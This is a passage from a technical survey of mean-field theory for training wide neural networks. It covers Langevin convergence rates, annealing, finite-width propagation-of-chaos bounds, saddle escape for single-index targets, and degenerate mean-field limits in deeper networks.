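A one-dimensional Gaussian with variance v satisfies this inequality with α = 1/v. If ρ is the same Gaussian shifted by m, then log(ρ/ν) has slope m/v everywhere. This gives I = m²/v² and KL = m²/(2v), so the two sides are equal.

Suppose that ν has two narrow peaks, each with half the mass, and that ρ has only the left one. The ratio ρ/ν is 2 throughout the left peak, so KL = log 2, or about 0.69. But the ratio changes only in the gap between the peaks, where ρ has almost no mass, so the Fisher information is tiny and α must be too. If ν has the form exp(−βΨ)/Z and a barrier of height h separates two equally deep valleys of Ψ, the density at the top of the barrier is e^(−βh) times the density at the bottom of the valleys. Neurons then cross between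 the valleys very rarely.

### Exponential convergence

The potential Ψ changes shape as the neurons move, so the standard theory of Langevin dynamics, which assumes a fixed potential, does not apply directly. Two independent papers solved this problem in the same way: Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*. For the current distribution ρ, they consider

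ρ̂(θ) = exp(−βΨ_λ(θ; ρ)) / Z,

which is where the neurons would settle if the potential kept its current shape. Nitanda and colleagues call ρ̂ the proximal Gibbs distribution. Convexity alone gives two inequalities, which Chizat calls the "entropy sandwich":

KL(ρ|ρ*)/β ≤ F(ρ) − F(ρ*) ≤ KL(ρ|ρ̂)/β.

The free energy falls at the rate (2/β²) I(ρ|ρ̂). If every possible ρ̂ satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with the same constant α, this rate is at least (4α/β²) KL(ρ|ρ̂). By the right-hand side of the sandwich, it is then at least (4α/β)(F(ρ) − F(ρ*)), and therefore

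F(ρₜ) − F(ρ*) ≤ e^(−4αt/β) · (F(ρ₀) − F(ρ*)).

(Both papers use a time unit half as long, so their exponent contains 2 instead of 4.) The result holds at any noise level, and the left-hand inequality of the sandwich implies that ρₜ itself converges to ρ*.

Nitanda and colleagues also allowed for steps of finite size. Under their bound, the excess free energy falls to ε after a number of steps proportional to (β²/(εα²)) log(1/ε). This number grows quickly as α shrinks because α is squared.

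### Finite networks trained indefinitely

These rates apply to infinitely wide networks. Nitanda and colleagues point out that the bound available to them on the error of a finite network grew exponentially with training time, which could cancel the benefit of longer training.

Chen, Ren and Wang (2022), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics*, compared the joint distribution of the N neurons with that of N independent draws from ρ*. They proved that the squared Wasserstein distance between the two, divided by N, falls exponentially to at most order 1/N, at a rate that does not depend on N. If the neurons start out independent, the largest deviation from the mean-field evolution over the whole of training also goes to zero as N grows.

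The proof applies the log-Sobolev inequality to one neuron at a time while holding the others fixed. This step is approximate because the neuron is itself one of the N that determine the potential, and correcting for this adds an error of order 1/N per neuron. Earlier results for interacting particles that hold for all time mostly required weak interactions or an interaction energy convex in the positions. Chen and colleagues require only that the risk be convex in the distribution, which holds for two-layer networks however strongly the neurons interact.

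Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu also obtained an error of order 1/N at all times, according to Glasgow and Bruna, who cite later bounds by Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023) and by Nitanda (2024). Chen and colleagues note that the first result requires a penalty that grows faster than the square of the weights, so it does not cover ordinary weight decay.

Another approach is to prove a log-Sobolev inequality for the joint distribution of all N neurons. A finite network then converges exponentially to its own stationary distribution, without the leftover error of order 1/N. The difficulty is keeping the inequality's constant from shrinking as N grows. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics with convex energy* (2024) achieves this when the objective is a convex function of the distribution plus a strongly convex potential, such as weight decay. Its weaker smoothness conditions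 also allow certain ReLU networks.

### The price of a small error

An accurate solution requires a large β, but a large β can make the log-Sobolev constant very small. Chizat gives an explicit bound for the squared error. Suppose that each neuron's contribution is at most K in absolute value and that the average label for any input is at most K′. The weight-decay term alone would make ρ̂ a Gaussian with variance 1/(βλ), which has the constant βλ. The data can raise or lower the potential by at most K(K + K′). Since the density depends on β times the potential, a standard result on perturbed distributions then gives

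α ≥ βλ e^(−2K(K + K′)β).

For example, take K = K′ = 1 and λ = 0.1. The guaranteed rate 4α/β is then 0.4 e^(−4β). At β = 1, cutting the excess free energy tenfold takes at most 314 units of time. At β = 10, the upper bound is about 10¹⁸. If each neuron has 12 parameters and the constant in the D/β bound is 1, getting within 0.1 of the best regularised risk requires β = 120, which raises the upper bound to about 10²⁰⁹.

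These figures are upper limits on the training time, and the true time can be much shorter. In the example with neurons θx, the potential is always a parabola with curvature λ. There are no barriers to cross, so α = βλ and the rate is 4λ at any temperature.

An experiment by Nitanda and colleagues also suggests that the general bound can be far too pessimistic. They trained 1,000 tanh neurons with β = 100 on 1,000 examples to reproduce a two-layer sigmoid network with five inputs. For neurons bounded by 1, Chizat's guaranteed rate would contain a factor of e^(−200) or less, yet the network came close to the optimum by the end of training. They could tell without knowing the optimal free energy, because KL(ρ|ρ̂)/β equals the gap between the free energy on the training set and a lower bound on its optimal value, computed from the network's errors. However, they had to estimate the entropy from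 the positions of the neurons.

Chizat mentions further limitations. The proof relies entirely on noise, so it does not capture whatever structure makes noiseless training succeed in practice. The entropy term may make the trained network less accurate. The bound on α does not cover ordinary neurons a·σ(w·x + b), whose contributions are unbounded. Unbounded neurons of the form (w·x)² can be handled, but only with strong weight decay and a loss function whose slope is bounded.

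### Lowering the temperature gradually

Annealing starts training with a lot of noise and gradually reduces it, instead of keeping β fixed. The early noise lets neurons cross barriers, and reducing it later lets them settle in good positions.

Chizat proved that annealing the temperature 1/β as a/log t, with a large enough constant a, makes the risk plus the weight-decay penalty approach its minimum, with an error of order (log log t)/(log t). If we ignore constants and the slowly growing numerator, an error of 0.01 requires log t = 100, or a time of about 10⁴³.

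Annealing therefore still takes time exponential in β. The constant a must be larger than the rate at which the bound on α shrinks with β, which is 4 in the numerical example. Cooling to β = 120 then requires log t to exceed 480, which means a time of more than 10²⁰⁸. A faster schedule cannot guarantee convergence in general, because researchers have known since the 1980s that it can fail even for particles that do not interact.

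Cooling much faster than the theorem allows can still help in practice. Chizat tested this on a related problem, in which 50 particles on a two-dimensional torus had to match a target distribution of ten points. The temperature fell as 20/(k + 1), where k is the number of steps, and the noise stopped after 800 steps. The annealed particles consistently reached a lower error than particles trained without noise, which got stuck in poorer local minima.

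### Attempts to avoid exponential time

Glasgow and Bruna observe that log-Sobolev assumptions often just replace an exponential number of neurons with an exponential running time. They add that two-layer networks which learn features typically need annealing, and cite 2024 work in which annealing leads to exponential running time. Their own theorem uses no noise and relies on the loss falling quickly.

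Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, keep the noise but bound the training loss directly, without a log-Sobolev inequality. They show that the loss decays exponentially to a floor, at a rate that does not depend on β. They assume that the width grows at least in proportion to β times the number of training examples, and that the weight decay matches the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights.

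### Injected noise and minibatch noise

In practice, most of the randomness in training comes from minibatches, the small random sets of examples that SGD uses to estimate each gradient. This noise differs in size and structure from the noise in the theorems.

Sampling examples at random perturbs each SGD step by an amount proportional to the step size s, so the variance per step is proportional to s². Training for time t takes t/s steps, so the total variance is proportional to s·t, which vanishes as s goes to zero. The mean-field limit of ordinary SGD therefore has no diffusion term. At a finite step size some noise remains, and averaging over B examples divides its variance by B, so the temperature of minibatch noise is roughly proportional to s/B.

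Injected noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction) and moves each neuron independently. Minibatch noise moves all neurons in response to the same examples, and only along the gradients of the neurons' contributions. It is also proportional to the errors y − f(x), so it disappears once the network fits every example, whereas injected noise continues at full strength.

Minibatch noise may therefore fail to free neurons from a trap. In the earlier network whose neurons contribute a·w·x and all start at the origin, the gradient is zero for every example, so no minibatch can move the neurons. Injected noise scatters them at the first step.

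The theory allows some noise that is not isotropic. Tsipory and colleagues note that the stationary distribution stays the same if the noise has a fixed covariance matrix and the training step multiplies the gradient by that matrix. Ordinary SGD does not meet this condition, because it applies no such matrix to the gradient and its noise covariance changes as the network learns.

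## How many neurons the limit needs, and for how long it holds

The convergence theorems for the mean-field limit apply to a finite network only while it stays close to the limit. Small random differences between the network and the limit can grow during training, so the width needed depends on how long the network trains. The bounds from 2018 require a width that grows exponentially with training time. Later work avoids this exponential growth for some targets, including some that are slow to learn because the neurons start near a saddle. At a saddle, the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall.

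### Comparing each neuron with a copy

The standard proof uses a coupling, which compares each neuron with an imaginary copy. The N neurons start at independent random draws from ρ₀, and each copy starts at the same point as its neuron. The neuron moves with the finite network's velocity v(θ; ρ), where ρ is the empirical measure of the neurons, while the copy moves with the velocity v(θ; ρₜ) of the infinite-width limit. Since ρₜ is not random, the copies do not influence one another, and at every time t they are N independent draws from ρₜ. If each neuron stays near its copy, the neurons are nearly independent too, a property called propagation of chaos.

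The velocities of a neuron and its copy differ for two reasons. The copies are only a sample from ρₜ, so an average over them misses the true average by about 1/√N. The neurons have also drifted from their copies, which changes the velocity by at most a constant M times the size of the drift. The largest gap g between a neuron and its copy therefore satisfies

dg/dt ≤ M g + δ, with δ of order 1/√N.

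Grönwall's inequality, a standard result on differential equations, turns this into

g(t) ≤ (δ/M)(e^(Mt) − 1).

With M = 1 and δ = 0.001 (about a million neurons), the bound is 0.0017 at t = 1, 0.15 at t = 5 and 22 at t = 10.

The random examples in SGD add a further error of about √(εT) in each direction by time T, where ε is the step size.

Mei and colleagues combined these errors in their 2018 theorem. With probability at least 1 − e^(−z²), the risk of the network differs from the risk of the limit throughout the time from 0 to T by at most

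C·e^(CT) · √max(1/N, ε) · [√(D + log(N/ε)) + z].

The constant C depends on the activation function and the data, but not on N, D or ε. The same bound applies to any function of a neuron's parameters, averaged over the neurons, as long as the function's values lie between −1 and 1 and its slope is at most 1.

Suppose that each neuron has D = 100 parameters, N = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁶ and z = 2, so the bound holds with probability 98%. The square root in front is 0.001 and the bracket is √(100 + 27.6) + 2 = 13.3, so the error term is about 0.013. With C = 1, the full bound is 0.036 at T = 1, which is useful. At T = 5 it is about 2, which is uninformative because two averages of a function with values between −1 and 1 cannot differ by more than 2. Keeping the same bound for each extra unit of time requires about e² ≈ 7.4 times as many neurons, and steps that are smaller by the same factor.

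The bound can be far larger than the actual error. In the earlier experiment with two Gaussians, a network of 800 neurons closely followed the limit up to t = 10, but with C = 1 and z = 2, the bound on its error is about 7,600.

### An instability that width only delays

Mei and colleagues did not expect to improve on the exponential growth in general, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics.

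Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be y = x₁. Each neuron has parameters θ and b and contributes θ²x₁ + (θ + b)x₂. If p is the average of θ² over the neurons and q is the average of θ + b, the risk is (1 − p)² + q². The velocities are

dθ/dt = 4(1 − p)θ − 2q and db/dt = −2q.

If every neuron starts at θ = 0 and b is drawn from a standard Gaussian, then p and q are both exactly 0 in the limit, so no neuron ever moves and the risk stays at 1. In a network with a million neurons, however, the average of b is typically about 0.001. This small q pushes θ away from 0, and the first term in θ's velocity then amplifies the movement. While θ is small, it grows in proportion to e^(2.83t). The risk is still 0.98 at t = 2, falls to about 0.25 by t = 3, and then goes to zero.

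In this example, the finite network succeeds even though the limit fails. Making the network 100 times wider reduces the initial q tenfold, which delays the escape by only (log 10)/2.83 ≈ 0.8 units of time. At any fixed time, a wide enough network is close to the limit, as the theorem states, but a network of any finite width eventually moves away from it unless the average of b is exactly 0.

### Removing the number of parameters

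The 2018 bound is small only if N is much larger than D, the number of parameters per neuron. This is stricter than Barron's theorem, in which the number of neurons does not depend directly on the input dimension. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, removed the discrepancy with a more careful coupling that separates the error due to width from the error due to step size. For networks with fixed output weights, the bound becomes

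K·e^(KT) · { [√(log N) + z]/√N + [√(D + log N) + z]·√ε },

where K is a constant that does not depend on D.

Suppose that each neuron has D = 10,000 parameters, and that there are N = 10⁶ neurons, the step size is ε = 10⁻⁹, and z = 2. Ignoring the constant prefactors, the old error term is 0.10, and smaller steps would not reduce it because 1/N is already larger than ε. The new error term is about 0.009, of which 0.006 comes from the width and 0.003 from the step size. The step size must still be much smaller than 1/D, so the number of training examples needed still grows in proportion to D.

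To separate two Gaussians, the earlier theorem required at least a constant times d neurons. The new bound requires only a constant number, but the number of examples is still proportional to d.

The 2019 theorem also covers trained output weights, which the earlier assumption of bounded contributions had excluded. With trained output weights, the exponential factor becomes e^(KT³). The velocity of a neuron's inner weights contains its output weight, so the sensitivity M can grow with the square of the output weights. The output weights can grow in proportion to time, so M can grow as t², and integrating t² from 0 to T gives a term of order T³. With K = 1 and T = 3, the factor rises from e³ ≈ 20 to e²⁷ ≈ 5 × 10¹¹.

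The analysis also shows how long the kernel limit describes a mean-field network. If the average over neurons is multiplied by α, the gap between the network and its linearisation is at most of order D^(3/2)t²/α, where t is time scaled so that the initial speed of learning is the same for every α. With D = 100 and α = 10⁶, this bound is about 0.001 at t = 1 and 0.1 at t = 10. Mei and colleagues found that, for a suitable initial scale, the kernel limit describes the beginning of training and the full mean-field equation describes what follows.

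### The size and shape of the fluctuations

An upper bound can exceed the typical error, which Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden calculated in 2018 to be of order 1/√N at a fixed time. Later central limit theorems made this rigorous and showed that the difference between the empirical measure and ρₜ, multiplied by √N, approaches a Gaussian random process as N grows.

In practice, people monitor a network's outputs or loss, not its empirical measure. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, extended the theorem to such quantities. If a quantity Φ depends smoothly on the distribution of neurons, its deviation from the limit is approximately the derivative of Φ applied to the deviation of the distribution. The deviation of Φ is therefore also Gaussian, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√N. Statisticians call this argument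 the delta method.

We can check it on the earlier example, in which each neuron contributes θx and the target is y = x. With 10,000 neurons that start from a standard Gaussian, the initial mean m of θ has a standard deviation of 0.01. The risk is (1 − m)², and its derivative at m = 0 is −2, so the initial risk is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training multiplies both the risk and its standard deviation by e^(−4t), so at t = 1 they are 0.0183 and 0.0004.

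For suitable quantities, Descours and Lacour also give a formula for the variance, which is the sum of a part from the random initial weights and a part from the random minibatches. The minibatch part is inversely proportional to the batch size. As a possible application, they describe a network that interpolates temperature measurements taken at different places and times. The derivatives of its output give an estimate of how fast heat spreads through the material, and the theorem gives the error bar from the network's finite width.

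These theorems hold at any fixed time as N goes to infinity, so they do not show how wide a network must be for long training. *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues, 2020) controls the fluctuations as time goes to infinity, provided that the loss falls at least as fast as t⁻⁴. But Glasgow and Bruna point out that this result takes the width to infinity before the time. This order removes terms involving the square of the gap between neurons and copies, and those terms can matter in any actual network.

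### Targets that start at a saddle

Slow escape arises naturally with high-dimensional inputs. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the target is single-index, meaning that it depends on only one direction, f*(x) = φ(w*·x), where w* is an unknown unit vector. Each neuron has a unit weight vector w, and its overlap u = w·w* measures how closely w aligns with w*. Two random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular when d is large, so the overlaps start at about ±1/√d.

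The time a neuron needs to find w* depends on the shape of φ. We can write φ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z and He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. For Gaussian inputs, polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated, and the average of He_k(w·x)·He_k(w*·x) is proportional to u^k. The lowest degree k ≥ 1 that appears in φ is the information exponent, k*. While u is small, the term of this degree dominates the correlation between neuron and target, so the force on the neuron is proportional to the derivative of u^k*. Leaving out constants,

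du/dt = u^(k*−1).

The table gives the time until the overlap is of order one, starting from u = 1/√d.

| Information exponent | Example | Time for d = 10,000 | Time for d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | z² − 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

For k* ≥ 3, the time is of order d^((k*−2)/2). If d goes to infinity along with N, all the overlaps start at 0 in the limit. For k* ≥ 2 this point is a saddle, and the solution of the limiting equation stays there forever. A finite network leaves the saddle because its random initial weights are not exactly perpendicular to w*. If only N goes to infinity, the limiting solution starts near the saddle and leaves it after the times given in the table.

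In *The Merged-Staircase Property* (2022), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz determined which targets avoid this problem when the inputs are d random signs and the target depends on only a few of them. Such a target is a sum of products of coordinates, and it has the merged-staircase property if the products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new coordinate. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second product introduces both x₂ and x₃.

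This matters when a neuron's weights on all coordinates start near zero. The term x₁ immediately gives w₁ a gradient. Once w₁ has grown, the term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁, and x₁x₂x₃ can then move w₃. Without the middle term, the gradient on w₂ is proportional to w₁w₃, which is small because w₃ is only about 1/√d at the start. The paper proves that the property is necessary for mean-field networks to learn the target from a number of examples proportional to d, and sufficient for almost all choices of the coefficients.

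Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning Time-Scales in Two-Layers Neural Networks*, studied the stages of learning for single-index targets, using proofs, less rigorous calculations and simulations. They propose that the network learns the target's polynomial components in order of degree, with long plateaus between rapid drops in the loss. Mei and colleagues had seen similar plateaus in experiments with ReLU neurons.

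When the relevant time does not grow with d, as with merged-staircase targets, the factor e^(CT) is a constant and the coupling bound is good enough. A time of order log d is manageable too, because e^(C log d) = d^C is polynomial in d. But for k* = 4 and d = 10,000, the bound contains a factor of roughly e^5000.

### Following the neurons away from the saddle

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) proved in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* that this exponential factor is unnecessary for some of these slow targets. The bound from Grönwall's inequality is calculated as if every gap grew at the worst possible rate throughout training, but near a saddle a neuron moves slowly and its gap grows slowly too.

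For k* = 4, the simplified equation is du/dt = u³. If a neuron and its copy differ by a small amount g, then dg/dt = 3u²g, so g grows in proportion to u³. As u rises from 0.01 to 1, the gap grows by a factor of 10⁶. The rise takes about 5,000 units of time, so assuming the largest growth rate throughout would give a factor of e^15,000. In terms of the dimension d, the true factor is only d^(3/2).

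Neurons also escape at very different times. With k* = 4, the escape time is proportional to 1/u², where u is the neuron's initial overlap, so a neuron with twice the overlap escapes in a quarter of the time. Among a million neurons, the largest initial overlap is about five times the typical one, so that neuron escapes in about 1/25 of the typical time. Glasgow and colleagues saw this uneven behaviour in a simulation with d = 32 and the target He₄.

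Because neurons escape the saddle at different times, an error in an early neuron can spread to later ones. The early neuron's gap grows as it leaves the saddle, which changes the network's output. This disturbs the neurons still near the saddle, and they amplify the disturbance when they escape. A long chain of such steps could make the error grow exponentially even if no single neuron amplifies it much. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out with a condition on how strongly neurons influence one another on average. Before neurons reach the target, they point in many different directions, and nearly perpendicular neurons have little effect on one another. Neurons close to the target direction influence one another more strongly, but there the loss pulls each one back towards w*, which shrinks the gaps.

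The theorem for single-index targets applies to neurons of length 1 with fixed output weights and the same activation function φ as the target. This function is an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients and k* ≥ 4. Evenness matters because for odd k* the force pushes negative overlaps up towards zero, where about half of the neurons can get stuck. Under these conditions, the time to reach a root-mean-square error of δ is at most of order d^((k*−2)/2)·δ^(−(k*−1)). The finite network follows the limit for this long if it has at least d^(13k*) neurons and d^(11k*) training examples.

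For d = 100 and k* = 4, these numbers are 10¹⁰⁴ neurons and 10⁸⁸ examples. With C = 1 and the simplified escape time of d/2, the exponential bound would require only about e^100, or 10⁴³, neurons. The polynomial bound is smaller only above d ≈ 300. The theorem therefore gives no practical width, but it shows that a network of polynomial width can learn features over a training time that grows as a power of d. Glasgow and colleagues believe this had not been proved before for ordinary networks with one hidden layer. The theorem also shows an advantage over the kernel limit, where the number of examples a very wide network needs is a power of d whose exponent grows with the full degree of φ, whereas here the exponent depends only on k*.

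The general version of the theorem also requires the target to be a network with finitely many neurons arranged symmetrically, such as in evenly spaced directions on a circle. Glasgow and colleagues do not believe that all of their conditions are necessary.

### A bound for all time

A network may also need a long time because the loss approaches zero slowly. With noise and weight decay, there are bounds that hold for all time, but the training time itself can be exponential. Glasgow and Bruna proved an all-time bound without noise. Their condition is that the limit's loss R(t), measured above its lowest possible value, falls fast enough for

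S = ∫₀^∞ √R(t) dt

to be finite. If the loss falls as t^(−c), this means c > 2.

The square root appears because the potential Ψ depends on the network's remaining errors. The gap between a neuron and its copy grows only where Ψ curves downwards, and the curvature is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error, √R(t), so the amplification disappears as the errors do. Over all of training, the gap grows by a factor of at most e^(CS), for another constant C. If R(t) is 1 until t = 1 and t⁻³ afterwards, then S = 1 + 2 = 3.

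Even without amplification, the sampling error of order 1/√N keeps pushing the neurons in the same direction, so their distance from the copies could grow without bound, as t/√N. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the difference between the outputs of the finite network and the limit rather than the difference between the neurons' positions. The loss quickly corrects combined movements of neurons that strongly affect the output, so the movements it corrects slowly have little effect on the output.

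A large displacement can have little effect on the output. For a single direction, an example equation is dX/dt = −λX + √λ·e. The displacement X approaches e/√λ, which can be large if λ is small, but its effect on the squared output is λX², which never exceeds e². With λ = 0.0001 and e = 0.01, the displacement approaches 1 while its effect stays below 0.0001.

This argument works up to a time of about N^(1/6). After that, the proof uses the fact that gradient flow never increases the loss. If both networks are close to the target at that time, they stay close to it and therefore to each other. With N = 10⁶, the proof switches to this second argument at about t = 10, ignoring constants. The loss at that point is 10⁻³, or N^(−1/2), if it falls as t⁻³, and 10⁻⁶, or 1/N, if it falls as t⁻⁶.

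In general, the mean squared difference between the two outputs is at most of order N^(−min(c,6)/6) at all times, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on d. The proof also covers finite training sets and finite step sizes, with further error terms. Numbers of neurons, examples and steps that are polynomial in d and 1/δ are then enough to reach a loss of δ.

The decay rate t⁻² is the boundary because the error is amplified by a factor of e^(CS). If c = 2, the integral S grows as log T up to time T, so the factor grows as T^C. Glasgow and Bruna can still prove a bound that falls as a power of N, but the power depends on C and may be very small. If c = 1, S grows as 2√T and the factor grows as e^(2C√T), which is faster than any polynomial in T. They do not know whether the finite network departs from the limit in such cases or whether a better proof would cover them.

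Even when c exceeds 2, the bound has a large constant. It multiplies d/N by exp(20C(B + c/(c − 2))), where B is the time before the loss starts to fall. With C = B = 1 and c = 3, the exponential is e^80, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. If B is of order log d, as for single-index targets with k* = 2, the exponential is still polynomial in d. For k* ≥ 3, B grows as a power of d, so the exponential is no longer polynomial in d. The theorem therefore does not replace the 2025 result for targets where training starts near a saddle and stays there for a long time.

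Glasgow and Bruna tested whether common examples satisfy the condition on the loss. Among the single-index examples described earlier, only the roughest target with two-dimensional inputs appeared to violate it. This fits the theory of Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, which gives a local decay rate of t⁻² for that target, exactly at the boundary of the condition. In further simulations with neurons on a sphere in three dimensions, smooth target distributions met the condition but one with singularities did not, although its loss still converged to zero.

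The single-index experiments used ReLU neurons and trained both layers. The theorem requires a smoother activation function and fixed output weights, though Glasgow and Bruna expect it to extend to trained output weights. The experiments measured how fast the loss fell in a single very wide network, which stood in for the limit. They therefore test the theorem's condition, but not how the error depends on width.

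## Mean-field limits of networks with several hidden layers

The mean-field results so far apply to networks with one hidden layer, while most networks in use have many. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers worked out the limit for the obvious extension, which divides by N in every layer. They found that in this limit, networks with three or more hidden layers do not learn if they start from ordinary random weights. A different scaling, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), lets every layer learn, but its convergence theorem assumes that training comes to a stop.

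### Weights that belong to pairs of neurons

A network with two hidden layers of N neurons each computes

h₁ⱼ(x) = uⱼ·x, h₂ᵢ(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ σ(h₁ⱼ(x)), f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(h₂ᵢ(x)).

Here h is a neuron's pre-activation, the total input to σ. With one hidden layer, each neuron has its own D parameters, so it corresponds to a point in a fixed D-dimensional space. With a second hidden layer, the weight Wᵢⱼ belongs to both neuron j in the first layer and neuron i in the second. Each second-layer neuron also has N incoming weights, so the dimension of its parameter space grows with the width, and there is no fixed space on which to define a limiting distribution.

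In *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks*, Nguyen (2019) identifies this sharing as the main obstacle. All neurons in a layer receive signals from the same neurons below, and each neuron's update depends on the layers on both sides. The neurons are therefore not separate particles that interact only through the network's output.

The risk is also no longer convex in the weight distributions. Suppose that σ(z) = z, the target is y = x with E[x²] = 1, and the weights in different layers are independent of one another. The output of a wide network is then the product of the three layers' average weights, times x. Let the average of u be 1. The network fits perfectly if W and a both average 1, and also if they both average −1. If we mix the two distributions equally in each layer, both averages become zero, and the risk is 1. In the earlier example with neurons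 a·w·x, an equal mixture of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) still fitted the data because each a stayed with its own w. In the deeper network, each output weight multiplies an average over many middle weights, so mixing layer by layer does not preserve this pairing.

### The first limits for deeper networks

Nguyen described each neuron by a random rule that produces its incoming weights, given the neurons in the layer below. Since each neuron averages over that whole layer, the randomness of individual weights cancels out, and only the rule's mean matters.

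The middle weights Wᵢⱼ need a learning rate proportional to N², while uⱼ and aᵢ need one proportional to N. This is because the gradient with respect to Wᵢⱼ contains the factor 1/N twice, once for each average it passes through, whereas the gradients with respect to uⱼ and aᵢ are of order 1/N.

Nguyen's derivation was not rigorous, but experiments supported it. Nguyen trained five networks on MNIST digits. Each had three hidden layers, and their widths ranged from 100 to 1,600 neurons per layer. The performance curves of the wider networks nearly coincided throughout training.

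Rigorous versions followed within a year. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud, 2021) reviews them. Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019) let all the widths go to infinity together and proved that the limiting equations have a unique solution. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019) let the widths go to infinity one layer at a time and proved a global convergence result for networks with two hidden layers.

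Nguyen and Pham (2020), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, found a description that also allows initial weights that are not independent. They give each neuron a label, drawn at random from a fixed distribution for its layer, and treat each weight as a function w(t, c₁, c₂) of time and the labels of the two neurons it connects. Averages over neurons become averages over labels:

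h₂(x, c₂) = E[w(t, C₁, c₂) σ(h₁(x, C₁))],

where C₁ is a random first-layer label. During training, each weight moves at a rate given by the activation at its lower end times the error signal at its upper end, averaged over the data. (A neuron's error signal is the derivative of the loss with respect to its pre-activation, rescaled to remove the factor 1/N.) The function w does not depend on N. To obtain a finite network, one draws N labels for each layer and reads the initial weights off the function.

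### A whole layer that acts like one neuron

Developers normally draw all initial weights independently. Pham and Nguyen (2020), in *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks*, credit Araújo and colleagues with discovering that this makes the mean-field limit degenerate in deeper networks.

The pre-activation h₂ᵢ is an average of N terms Wᵢⱼ σ(h₁ⱼ). If the weights Wᵢⱼ are independent with mean μ, this average approaches μ·E[σ(h₁)] for every i by the law of large numbers. At infinite width, all neurons in the second layer therefore compute the same function of the input.

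The weights between the second and third layers of a network with four hidden layers all change by the same amount, because each update is the product of a second-layer activation and a third-layer error signal. All second-layer neurons have the same activation and, by the same argument applied backwards from the output, all third-layer neurons receive the same error signal. The neurons in each of these layers therefore stay identical throughout training, and the whole layer can do no more than a single neuron.

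In practice the initial weights usually have mean zero, which is worse, because the shared pre-activation is then zero. In a network with three hidden layers, N = 1,000 and standard Gaussian weights inside the averages, the second layer's pre-activations have a typical size of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, because each is an average of 1,000 independent terms with mean zero. An activation function such as tanh is almost linear near zero and passes on signals of the same size, so the next average shrinks them again, to about 0.001 in the third layer. The error signals shrink in the same way as they travel back from the output.

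The table below shows how these factors slow the first step of training, compared with a network whose signals are all of order one.

| Weights | Activation below | Error signal above | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 1 | 1 (the data) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Layer 3 to output | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

All four speeds go to zero as N grows, so the infinitely wide network starts at a stationary point. With only two hidden layers, the middle weights receive an activation of order one from below and an error signal of order one from above, so they can start learning. With L hidden layers, the middle weights slow down by a factor of N^((L−2)/2) and the input and output weights by N^((L−1)/2).

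Hajjar and colleagues proved that with four or more layers of weights (L ≥ 3), the output of the infinitely wide network remains zero after any number of SGD steps. Their theorem assumes independent Gaussian initial weights and a smooth activation function with σ(0) = 0, such as tanh or GELU. It does not cover ReLU, but they observed the same behaviour in experiments. With a sigmoid, for which σ(0) = ½, the first step changes the output, but by the same amount for every input.

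Hajjar and colleagues showed that training works if the learning rates are larger for the first step and then drop back to their usual size. With three ReLU layers, the first step needs rates larger by a factor of √N for the middle weights and N for the others. This step gives the middle weights a component that is correlated with the activations they multiply, so the terms in each average stop cancelling and the signals grow to order one. A second step at the same rates would make the signals explode.

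They tried two other remedies. Initial weights with a non-zero mean let the network leave the stationary point, but its weights then move together as described above. Not dividing the neurons' offsets by N also gets training started, but the updates then depend only weakly on the input. Both problems hurt learning in their image classification experiments.

### Convergence theorems in the mean-field scaling

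Networks with two hidden layers avoid the stationary point even with independent initial weights. Pham and Nguyen (2021) proved in *Global Convergence of Three-layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime* that, for these networks, if the limit of SGD converges in a suitable sense, it reaches a global optimum. Their theorem needs no noise or penalty on the weights, like Chizat and Bach's theorem for one hidden layer, but it does not share that theorem's requirement of a convex loss.

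Their 2020 note extends the result to any depth, provided that the initial weights are correlated in a particular way. The proof starts from the output weights. If training converges, they eventually stop moving, so

E[e(x) σ(h(x, c))] = 0

for almost every neuron c in the last hidden layer, where e(x) is the average derivative of the loss with respect to the output at input x. In other words, the remaining error is uncorrelated with the activation of every neuron. If these neurons are so diverse that sums of their activations can approximate any function of x, then the error is uncorrelated with every function, including itself, and must be zero. For the squared error, the output then equals the average label for each input, and no function of any kind has a lower risk.

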